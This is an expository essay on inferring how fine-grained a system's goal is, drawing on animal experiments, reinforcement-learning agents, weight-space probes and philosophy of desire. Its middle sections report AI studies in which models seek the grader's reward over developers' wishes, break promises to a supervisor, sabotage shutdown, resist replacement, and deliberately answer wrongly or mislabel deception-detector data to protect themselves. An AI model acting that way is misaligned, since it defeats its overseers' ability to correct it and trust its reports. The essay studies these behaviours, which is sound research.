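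If a meal doesn't change which lever a rat prefers, the rat may want any kind of food, or it may have no goal and press the lever out of habit. Psychologists often use this test to detect habits. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* used a single lever and fed the rats either the pellets they earned by pressing it or other pellets they had never had to work for. The paper concludes that cocaine made their behaviour habitual. But a rat that wanted any kind of food would also press equally after either meal, so the result alone doesn't distinguish a habit from a coarser goal.

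The number of levers may matter too. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had a choice of two levers and two foods. All three groups pressed less for the food they had just eaten, regardless of drug treatment (F(1, 27) = 26.33, p < 0.001). Failing to show a specific goal in one version of the test is therefore weak evidence that an animal can't have one.

Even a clear success does not rule out a coarser goal. A rat might want whatever tastes best at the moment, remember which lever earns which food, and find sucrose dull after an hour of it. It would press the same levers as a rat that had separate desires for sucrose and maltodextrin. The test shows that the rat's choice depends on which food it expects, but the specific food may be part of only its beliefs about how to get something tasty. An experimenter could give Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse one lever for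 mozzarella and one for cheddar, and let it eat its fill of mozzarella. If the mouse then pressed only for cheddar, it would be distinguishing between the cheeses, but the experimenter would not know whether it cared about mozzarella as such or about soft, mild cheese.

### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known case in AI involves a substitute for the intended goal rather than a finer version of it. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

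More varied training changed what the agent learned. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training, and the agent could then collect coins from any part of the level.

Success rates can hide the difference between the two goals. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained with the coin at the end still got it in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. It ran into many of the coins on its way to the end, and when it missed one, it kept going.

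### Pleasing the grader

Separating two goals can be harder in a language model than in an experiment where a coin can be moved away from a wall. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and the model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

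The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the goals by changing the model's beliefs and leaving its task alone. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy's documents might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and developers who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents described the opposite preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure is

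gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the developers prefer them)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows the developers has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

Researchers first tried documents about one party at a time, which didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain way of writing lists, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and complied. Similarly, a model that wants to please users might copy the grader's preferences because it assumes that users share them. If the model is told that users and the grader disagree, that assumption can no longer explain the copying.

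The researchers also had reasons not to state the preferences in the prompt. The model would probably not believe that OpenAI's leadership had strong views on quotation marks, and it might recognise the claim as a test.

To check the measure, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points on one feature of coding style. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that this version had learned its new goal less thoroughly than the others. This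 explanation is plausible, but it means they couldn't be certain of the right answer even for models they had trained themselves.

They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence on coding style grew during training, whether it was set against the users, the leadership or an invented EU law. When any two of those three were set against each other, the balance between them changed much less. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to everything in the documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

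In an experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
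| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often when it believed that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made an enormous difference. In a second experiment, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

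Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests for their code. If the measure works, these models should follow the grader more than the original models do. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

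The experiments are good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint gave more weight to the grader's verdict than to its developers' wishes, at least on these tasks, but they don't show why. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who worry about reward-seeking should take several neighbouring motivations just as seriously. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. An AI that wanted the highest total reward over many episodes would also do what the grader rewards on a single programming task. Researchers could tell the two apart only with a task in which a low score now leads to higher scores later.

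Although the researchers chose what the models would believe, the models didn't always recall it, which makes the results harder to interpret. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader prefers single quotes but not that the leadership prefers double quotes. A model that has forgotten this disagreement might use single quotes to please everyone. The researchers found that models recalled the documents poorly in some environments, so a small gap there could mean either that a model ignores the grader or that it didn't think of the grader's preference.

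### Staying on or finishing the task

An AI system that resists being switched off may want to keep running, or it may only want to finish its work. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that o3 and some other models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked which of the two goals explained the sabotage.

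The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar task. The model used a command to request each problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down, so it could never submit its answers if it complied. The team counted anything except immediately making the request as non-compliance, and ran about a thousand episodes for each version of the task.

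| Version of the task | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instructions to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after it submits its answers | 100% |

The last version separates the two goals best, because once the answers are submitted, a model that only wanted to finish has no reason to resist shutdown, while a model that wants to keep running still does. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 episodes, so its true rate of resistance in this version is very probably below 0.3%. Neither o3 nor o4-mini resisted in 500 episodes each. Gemini's reasoning in other versions also fits the simpler explanation that it only wanted to finish. Whenever it failed to comply after being told to allow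 a shutdown, it wrote that it had to complete its task or save its progress.

This doesn't rule out a weaker preference for survival. In all three versions with full compliance, somebody told the model to shut down, and it may follow such orders even if it would rather keep running. A reader of the post similarly objected that models may recognize that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to explicit instructions. The team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation is possible. To detect one, an experimenter needs to give the model a choice that its instructions leave open, just as an observer can detect a tie-breaker only when two plans have equal chances of winning.

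*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this. In its test, a model says whether a company should replace one AI system with another. The model answers once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures. A model that wants the better system should recommend the same one both times. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in that test favoured themselves most when the replacement was only slightly better. This fits a weak preference that matters mainly when the options are close. But the test records only what models recommend, and they might act differently.

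Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models tools and put them in simulated jobs where a person handed them decisions about their own future. They defined self-preservation as anything an agent does, for whatever motive, to stop, delay or undo a decision to switch off, replace, limit or retrain it. Self-preservation occurred in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the definition covers any motive, these rates include agents that were only trying to finish their work.

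To find out whom the agents were protecting, the researchers kept a decision the same and changed who would bear its cost.

| Decision | When the agent bears the cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts used to train a deception detector | 21% mislabelled deceptive ones if it would monitor the agent | 7% if it would monitor another agent or a human employee |
| Answer a knowledge test | 24% gave wrong answers on purpose if a high score meant replacement and deletion | 5% if the score had no such effect |
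| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% resisted | 54% if the memory also held the only copy of a clinic's notes |
| Carry out a cost cut | 51% resisted if it removed the agent | 64% if it removed an ordinary tool |

A drive to finish the assigned task can't explain the first two rows. The agents were assigned to label transcripts and answer questions, and they did this work worse when doing it well would count against them. Concern for the agent's own survival explains little in the last two rows. Agents were far more willing to delete themselves than to delete a clinic's records, and they defended an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves.

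The figures pool all 15 models, so they don't show that any one model has both motives. One model may have given many of the wrong answers on the knowledge test while a different one protected the clinic's notes. The knowledge test also combines two threats, so an agent that gives wrong answers may want to avoid deletion, or it may want to keep its job and not care what happens to its weights.

Changing the stakes provides further evidence of separate motives. When agents faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked what the person wanted fell from 24% to 12%. Agents mentioned their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, but still mentioned the task in 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the episodes in which agents mentioned the task. The stated reasons therefore changed with what was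 at risk, though an agent's stated reason may not be its real one.

### Agents that recognise a test

Language models, unlike rats and Go programs, often flag that they may be in an experiment about their goals. In a third of the episodes where Gemini didn't comply with Google DeepMind's original shutdown message, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the real puzzle. When the instructions had told it to allow a shutdown, it failed to comply in fewer episodes but raised this possibility in 89% of them. Some of the apparent resistance may have been an attempt to solve the puzzle as Gemini interpreted it.

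Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three models, two of which called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. But this comparison can't show what the same models would do if they were convinced the situation was real.

A test for reward-seeking can give the opposite of the correct result if the model recognizes it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It made the same choice as a model that cares about users, even though it was seeking reward. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers put the preferences into training documents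 partly to avoid this problem, but they warn that a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its real preferences.

A model may have a finer goal than the one the experimenter is looking for, such as serving users whenever somebody might be checking. To separate this from the goal of serving users, the experimenter has to vary whether the model thinks anyone is checking. Because the experimenter is always checking, the test works only if the model wrongly believes at times that nobody is.

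## Can looking inside a system show which goal it has?

If an observer could read a goal from a system's internal states, it would matter less whether the system classified its situation as a test. The observer could record the system's activations while it ran, or study its weights without running it. Researchers have tried both, usually with probes.

### What a probe learns from its labels

The simplest probe multiplies each activation h by a number w, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

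p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Training adjusts the w's and b until p is close to 1 for examples with one label and close to 0 for examples with the other. More complicated probes, which are small neural networks, also learn from labels. The researcher therefore needs examples of systems known to have the goal and systems known not to have it, but the probe is meant to find out which systems have it.

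The labels used to train a probe could come from the reward that each system received in training. But if a researcher labelled the CoinRun agents "seeks the coin", the resulting probe would detect agents that run to the right. The labels could also come from instructions, such as telling a language model to win or to win by six games, but the probe may then learn to recognise the instruction, whether or not the model follows it. Labels based on behaviour can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour.

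A probe's labels determine how finely it distinguishes goals, wherever the labels come from. A probe trained to separate players who try to win from players who don't will probably put a player who wants to win by a wide margin in the first group. The researcher could add a third label for that goal, but would first have to think of it and find or train some players who have it.

### How sparse was the reward?

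Xu and Rivera labelled policies by how they were produced rather than by particular goals. They describe three ways to produce a policy. The first is to pick an action for each state at random. The second is to give every transition between states a random reward, then find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for those rewards. The third is the same as the second, except that only a few transitions get a substantial reward, which should require policies that look further ahead.

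The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio:

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

A problem with ten states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰ possible policies, about a million, and choosing actions at random makes them all equally likely. If a policy is optimal for one in ten thousand reward functions, its score is the ratio of that probability to its probability under random actions, or about 105. The ratio can also compare sparse rewards with random actions or with dense rewards. Unlike MEG, it doesn't take a suspected goal as an input. A policy scores well by being good for many reward functions, so the score can't identify which one the policy serves.

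Going through all the reward functions would take too long, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on equal numbers of two kinds of policies, one more goal-directed than the other. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of being the more goal-directed kind, Bayes' rule gives the ratio G = p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

The experiment used 10,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, with optimal policies for half and random policies for the rest. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, since policies that often did so were more likely to be random. Policies that passed through states with many exits were more likely to be optimal. The same clues weren't enough for the classifiers to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

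Tests on a simulated taxi gave mixed results. A classifier could tell policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then altered 70 to 80 actions in some other taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have made those policies look much less goal-directed. The ratings hardly changed, and they count this as evidence against their classifiers.

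For their last experiment, they trained Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B further on school maths problems. One version got feedback on one random token in each text and another on every token, and a classifier learned to distinguish the two by their activations. They then applied it to versions trained on a different set of maths problems. It rated the one-token version as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token version and then the fully trained version. A second classifier, trained only on the ten-token and full versions, also put one-token training at the sparse end. This is reasonable evidence that the classifiers had picked up something about sparseness that carries over between datasets.

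Every version was learning to predict the next token of a maths solution, so the result isn't evidence about goals. The classifier couldn't separate coarser goals from finer ones in the ten-state problems either. A reward for reaching state 3 and a reward for reaching state 3 or state 4 are both sparse, so the classifier would give policies for either the same label.

### Reading a task from the weights

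Rajcic and Søgaard tested more directly whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points into two groups that a straight line could separate, but the groups were in different places in the two tasks. They then used other classifiers to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights. When there were enough networks for a meaningful result, these classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that so many different sets of weights can achieve a given goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

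Neither task was a finer version of the other, which seems to make the result worse for probes, since a classifier that can't tell two unrelated tasks apart has little hope of telling winning from winning widely. But the classifiers failed to extract information that was in the weights. A network's weights completely determine what it does, so unless one line happened to solve both tasks, anyone could have sorted the networks by running each on a few points.

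A tiny invented network shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂. One task requires w₁ × w₂ = 6 and the other requires w₁ × w₂ = −6. Training on the first task may end with the weights (2, 3) or (−2, −3), and training on the second with (2, −3) or (−2, 3). Each weight averages zero in both tasks, and no straight line separates the first task's two points from the second's. The product of the weights does separate them, but a classifier that receives the weights as a plain list has to learn to multiply them.

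A further complication in larger networks is that the neurons in a hidden layer, between the input and the output, have no fixed order. If two of them swap places and keep their connections, the list of weights changes but the network computes the same thing. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, so a sample of a thousand networks can cover only a small fraction of them.

Rajcic and Søgaard considered whether their classifiers were to blame, but thought not, because linear and non-linear ones failed alike. However, both kinds worked from raw weights, and *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) showed how much that can matter. It used small networks that each stored one picture by returning the brightness at any position. A classifier had to identify what was in the picture from the network's weights alone, choosing from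 ten possible answers.

| Classifier | Handwritten digits | Items of clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on the raw weights | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| The same, with reordered copies added in training | 29.3% | 22.8% |
| The same, after matching up neurons between networks | 59.0% | 47.8% |
| Network whose answer doesn't depend on neuron order | 85.7% | 67.1% |

The ordinary classifier was non-linear and still did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had hidden layers, their result may have the same explanation.

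Classifiers that ignore neuron order have improved since. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes a version that works for transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) proved that such classifiers are universal, meaning they can in principle learn essentially any property of the function a network computes. The proof relies on mild assumptions about the weights, and the result has some exceptions.

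Even plain classifiers can sometimes tell from a network's weights what it was trained to do. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used thousands of small networks trained to imitate simple machines. Given the weights as a list, the best classifiers identified with 100% accuracy which of five machines a network imitated. For a set of 100 machines that were more complicated, the best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025) reports that a classifier given a network's weights could tell far more often than chance which class of input the network recognised.

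Clemens also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a finer variant. Each of the five machines had a near-copy with one extra rule: after a certain sequence of three commands, its next three outputs were reversed. The two behave identically until someone enters the sequence. The best of six classifiers separated networks imitating the original from networks imitating the near-copy with 99% or 100% accuracy for three of the machines, 71% for a fourth, and 55%, close to guessing, for the fifth. So weights can reveal a difference that behaviour almost never shows, though not reliably. However, the classifiers were given 800 labelled examples of each kind, and the labels already marked which networks imitated the machine with the extra rule. The classifiers may also have detected traces of the different training data rather than the rule itself.

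Language models can now read small networks without labelled examples of this sort. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a mid-sized open model the 1,218 weights of networks that play a repeated two-player game. The model had to write out each network's strategy as a list of states, giving the move to make in each state and the state to go to next. It recovered the whole strategy in 62 of 66 replies. Reordering and rescaling the hidden neurons made no measurable difference.

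Knowing a network's strategy doesn't establish its goal, though. A network that copies its opponent's last move may be doing the best thing for many different sets of payoffs. An observer who can read the weights can look for situations in which two goals would lead to different moves, without waiting for them to arise. Finding such situations seems to be harder than reading the strategy. When Crayton altered a network so that it made the wrong move in one state, only 5 of the model's 18 replies gave the shortest sequence of play that exposed the mistake.

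### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on their experiment. One mouse may find cheese by smell and another by remembering the route. Both seek cheese, but their brain activity may have little in common. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that the same mental state can exist in physically different forms. A probe trained on mice that find cheese by smell might miss the goal in a mouse that relies on memory, and a single mouse might use both methods.

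Ignoring the order of neurons doesn't help here, because the two mice differ in what they compute. The researcher needs a sample that includes both kinds, but can't be sure of having thought of every kind. Xu and Rivera acknowledge a version of this problem when they say they hadn't shown that their classifier worked on other types of model. The argument is weaker against a probe that a researcher trains and uses on the same system. It also doesn't rule out a probe that learns several patterns for one goal.

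Their other argument is that the environment partly determines what a goal is. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same. A therapist may tell a client that he is really looking for recognition. A complete record of either person's internal states would not contain the goal under the name an observer gives it.

A probe of the astronaut might find a representation of the Evening Star, and an observer who knows that the Evening Star is Venus can then identify the destination. The mouse that searches for something yellow is a harder case. If everything yellow in its grid is cheese, a probe with the labels "cheese" and "no cheese" will work perfectly there. Only something yellow that isn't cheese, such as a lemon, would show that the label is wrong, so without one the observer learns no more from looking inside the mouse than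 from watching it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a system has to represent a goal to reach it. They cite a 2024 *Nature* study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues. As Rajcic and Søgaard summarise it, the mice learned a general structure for the task, and their brains encoded progress through it at each step. This guided the mice towards several possible outcomes without an explicit representation of any one goal. If AI systems work in the same way, a probe for a specific goal may not find one.

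A signal inside a system that tracks progress towards the system's goal might show how detailed that goal is. Suppose a tennis player leads by three games late in a match. If she only wants to win, she is close to her goal, but if she wants to win by six games, she is still far from it. A signal that measured her progress would be high in the first case and low in the second. The signal would have to measure progress towards the outcome and not, say, how much of a familiar routine she had completed. The observer would also have to record it when the two goals imply different amounts of progress.

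### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It received each grid as text, with letters marking its own position and the target, then wrote out some reasoning and chose a step. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, with varying amounts of wall.

The prompt told the model to reach the target in as few steps as possible, which is a finer goal than just reaching it. The study measures the broader goal by the success rate, which is how often the model arrived within a step limit, and the finer goal by the share of optimal moves, which are steps along a shortest path. Larger grids and more walls made the model's moves worse. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference. A model that had learned something like "go right", as the CoinRun agents had, should have done badly on some of the rotated, reflected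 or swapped grids.

Useless keys did affect the model. In the grid without a door, 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In the test with two equally short routes, it reached the target in 71.4% of runs when one route had a key and in 75.5% when neither did, even though its share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key. The differences are small, but they show that a measure of the finer goal (optimal moves) can rise while a measure of the coarser one (reaching the target) falls. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training data.

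They then looked for a representation of the grid in the model's activations. They gave a probe the coordinates of one square and the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model started reasoning. The probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the target, a wall or nothing, and repeating this for every square produced a map. A small neural network used as the probe got about 70% of squares right, and up to 76% on grids 11 squares wide, where a linear probe got only 39%.

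The probe labelled the target's true square as the target in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid. But it also gave that label to several nearby squares, so most of the squares it marked as the target were wrong. The square it rated most probable was less than two steps from the true one on average, even in the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues used the maps to separate inaccurate beliefs from a lack of interest in the target. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They infer that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid. This is plausible, but some of the agreement would arise by chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so many mistakes will look optimal on a map with the target in slightly the wrong place, whatever caused them. Conversely, of the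 moves that were mistakes on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were optimal on the real grid. At every grid size, the real grid accounted for at least as many of the model's moves as the map did, so the model can't have been relying on the map alone.

The model chose best when it was close to the target, which is evidence against a coarse goal such as getting to the right part of the grid. An agent with that goal would have no reason to prefer one direction over another once it was in the area. The map could be blurry even if the goal is precise, because the model's estimate of the target's location may be uncertain, or because the probe used activations from only three tokens. The exact position was still in the prompt, and the model could look it up again while it reasoned. After reasoning, the map was even less accurate, at about 60%, although a probe for the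 model's next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%.

A perfectly sharp map wouldn't show which goal the model has either. The probe learned to find the square that the prompt marks as the goal, and in every grid the prompt also told the model to go there. The probe might work just as well on a model told to avoid that square. To find out, the researchers would need grids where the marked square wasn't the model's destination.

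### Does the system use what the probe finds?

A probe can show that a system's activations contain certain information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) emphasises that this doesn't establish whether later steps of the computation use that information. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

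How well a probe can read information from a network's activations is not a reliable guide to whether those activations affect the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in a picture. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them.

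The Go program SAI calculates its chance of winning from its expected lead, so anyone who looked inside would find an estimate of the lead even when SAI was playing only to win. Finding such an estimate in a network is therefore no evidence that the network plays to win by a wide margin. Showing that the network uses the estimate isn't enough either. If someone raised SAI's estimate of the lead after a certain move, SAI would become more likely to play that move even when playing only to win, because a bigger lead makes winning more likely.

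The intervention has to change the margin and leave the chance of winning unchanged. Suppose SAI estimates a lead of 10 points after either of two moves, with β = 0.5, where β measures how certain the estimate is. Its chance of winning is 99.3% with either move. An experimenter then doubles the estimated lead after the second move and halves β. The chance of winning is still 99.3%, because it depends on β × lead, which is still 5. A version of SAI that plays only to win still rates the two moves equally. A version that subtracts 18 points from its lead, to play for a wide win, now rates the first move at 1.8% and the second at 62%. If the edit makes the program switch to the second move consistently, the margin affects its choices independently of the chance of winning.

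This is easy to describe for SAI because its designers gave it separate estimates of the lead and of β. In a language model, a researcher would first have to find the equivalents. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes two requirements for methods that erase what a probe has found and then check whether behaviour changes. The edit has to be complete, leaving no other copy of the information, and selective, leaving everything else intact. For an edit to the margin, being selective mainly means not changing the estimated chance of winning.

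Neither requirement is easy to meet. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the target's position in GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations. They ran the model on two small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the target and called for different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. In 456 attempts, copying activations in a single layer never changed the model's move. Copying them in all layers at once did change it, provided the researchers chose the right tokens. But copying every layer for the tokens that describe the grid is close to giving the model the other grid to read, so it shows little about where the model stores the target's position or how it uses it.

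*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same model, tried to recover the model's goal as well as its beliefs. It used the model's activations to assign values to states, fitting the values to best explain the model's moves. In states that the method hadn't seen, the values predicted 45.2% of moves when the activations came from after the reasoning and 29.2% when they came from before it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Recovering these values comes closer to locating a goal inside a model than recovering a map does. But the method learned the values from the model's moves, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same moves in that grid.

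Okcu and colleagues also tried to steer the model. A probe could estimate fairly well how decided the model was from activations near the end of its reasoning, but adding a pattern of activations associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Changing the written reasoning worked far better. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it, including in 62.5% of cases where it had already given the move it would otherwise have made a probability of at least 95%.

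Okcu and colleagues point out that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information. Similarly, if an edit to the margin changed nothing, the model's goal might only be to win, or the edit might have missed another place where the model stores the score.

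## How specific are desires and intentions?

A tennis player who says before a match that she wants to win would probably not be pleased to win because her opponent had food poisoning. That win would meet the goal she stated, so she seems to have a more specific one, such as winning a fair match. But nobody would accuse her of lying. Some philosophers think her statement is true but leaves out part of what she wants. Others think a true statement of a desire gives its whole content, and they explain her disappointment some other way.

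### Fiona's fish

In 2013, the philosopher Delia Graff Fara gave the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. A poisoned minnow is a fish, but catching one would not satisfy any desire of Fiona's, because she wants something she can eat. Fara first made the argument in a paper published under the name Delia Graff. *Desires, Scope and Tense* (Graff, 2003) gives three earlier examples: David wants to catch a fish, Max hopes to get a pet for Christmas, and Will wishes he were somewhere warmer. All of this can be true even if a diseased guppy would not satisfy David, a pet flea would not fulfil Max's hope, and Will has no wish to stand in a desert at noon in July.

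She argues in four steps against the specification principle, which holds that the words after "wants" give the exact content of the desire.

1. David wants to catch a fish.
2. If he has a desire whose exact content is that he catches a fish, then any outcome in which he catches a fish satisfies it.
3. Catching the guppy would not satisfy any desire of David's.
4. So David has no desire with exactly that content, although it is true that he wants to catch a fish.

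Fara doesn't dispute step 2, that a desire is satisfied whenever its full content comes true. She denies only that the report of the desire has to give that full content.

Fara rejects the objection that the report is false but close enough to the truth for everyday purposes. She agrees that people constantly say false things for convenience, but thinks they can usually tell when they are doing it, and nobody has that impression when they say that David wants to catch a fish. An opponent could also say that the guppy satisfies David's desire but not David. Fara accepts that a person's desire can be satisfied when the person isn't, for example when getting what they wanted has horrible consequences. But she can imagine a David whose only desire in the matter is for a large, healthy fish, and it still seems true that he wants to catch a fish.

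She suggests replacing the specification principle with the claim that "A wants C" is true when A has a desire whose exact content entails C. Suppose Harry wants to eat exactly seventeen bananas. Seventeen is a lot of bananas, so he wants to eat many bananas. But if he miscounts and eats eighteen, he has eaten many bananas without satisfying his desire.

This suggestion is too permissive, because it makes every coarser report follow from a finer desire. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) point out in *Getting what you want* that someone can want to die quickly without wanting to die. There is a similar doubt about the player who has bet her savings on a six-game margin. Fara's rule implies that she wants to win, even though a narrow win is no use to her.

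The exceptions may arise because a desire report compares options. According to Blumberg and Hawthorne, in *Desire*, whether someone wants something depends on how they rank the alternatives the context supplies. If the alternatives are a quick death and a slow one, a patient may want to die quickly. Once staying alive is among the alternatives, the same patient doesn't want to die. If this is right, how much detail a report needs depends partly on what the speakers are comparing.

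### Millie's milk and Trina's tree

Fara's argument relies on a judgement about when people get what they want, and her opponents don't share it. Grant and Phillips-Brown reach the same conclusion from what people are disposed to do. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing stops her from getting it, but she doesn't drink it.

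They argue against the principle that someone who wants p has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the outcomes where p is true. Their argument uses a second principle, that someone with such a desire is disposed to do whatever they believe will bring p about. Millie wants to drink milk. She believes that by drinking the spoiled milk she would be drinking milk, but she is not disposed to drink it. By the second principle, she has no desire that just any drink of milk would satisfy, so the first principle is false.

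The word "exactly" is needed because a looser match between the desire and p would give absurd results. Suppose Millie desires fresh milk. Every outcome that satisfies her desire is one in which she either drinks fresh milk or sprains her ankle, but she isn't disposed to meet that either/or condition by spraining her ankle. Every outcome in which she drinks fresh milk and poisons her mother also satisfies her desire, but she isn't disposed to do both. The connection between desire and action holds only when what she desires is described at the right level of detail.

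Perhaps Millie is disposed to drink any milk, but her dislike of sour things keeps her from acting on it. People often have dispositions they don't act on. Portia, for example, is disposed to buy a Porsche because she would love to drive fast and make her friends envious, but she doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that Portia sees something attractive in the car, whereas Millie sees nothing attractive in the milk.

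For anyone who isn't convinced, they describe Trina, whose neighbour has put up a full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*. Trina wants to have a tree planted by the end of the day to hide it. The only trees she thinks she can get are bonsais, which are far too small. She doesn't care whether someone who offers to plant one for her, at no cost and out of the way, does so. No competing desire can be holding her back, because she has nothing against the bonsai.

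Trina's case also shows how to test the content of a desire, at least in principle. To find out whether a person wants p as such, an experimenter offers p without the other features that might have made it attractive, and without any drawbacks. The person has to believe that accepting would bring p about. This test can distinguish a desire for any tree from a desire for a tree that hides the statue. Someone who wanted any tree should be willing to press a button to have the bonsai planted, while Trina has no reason to press it.

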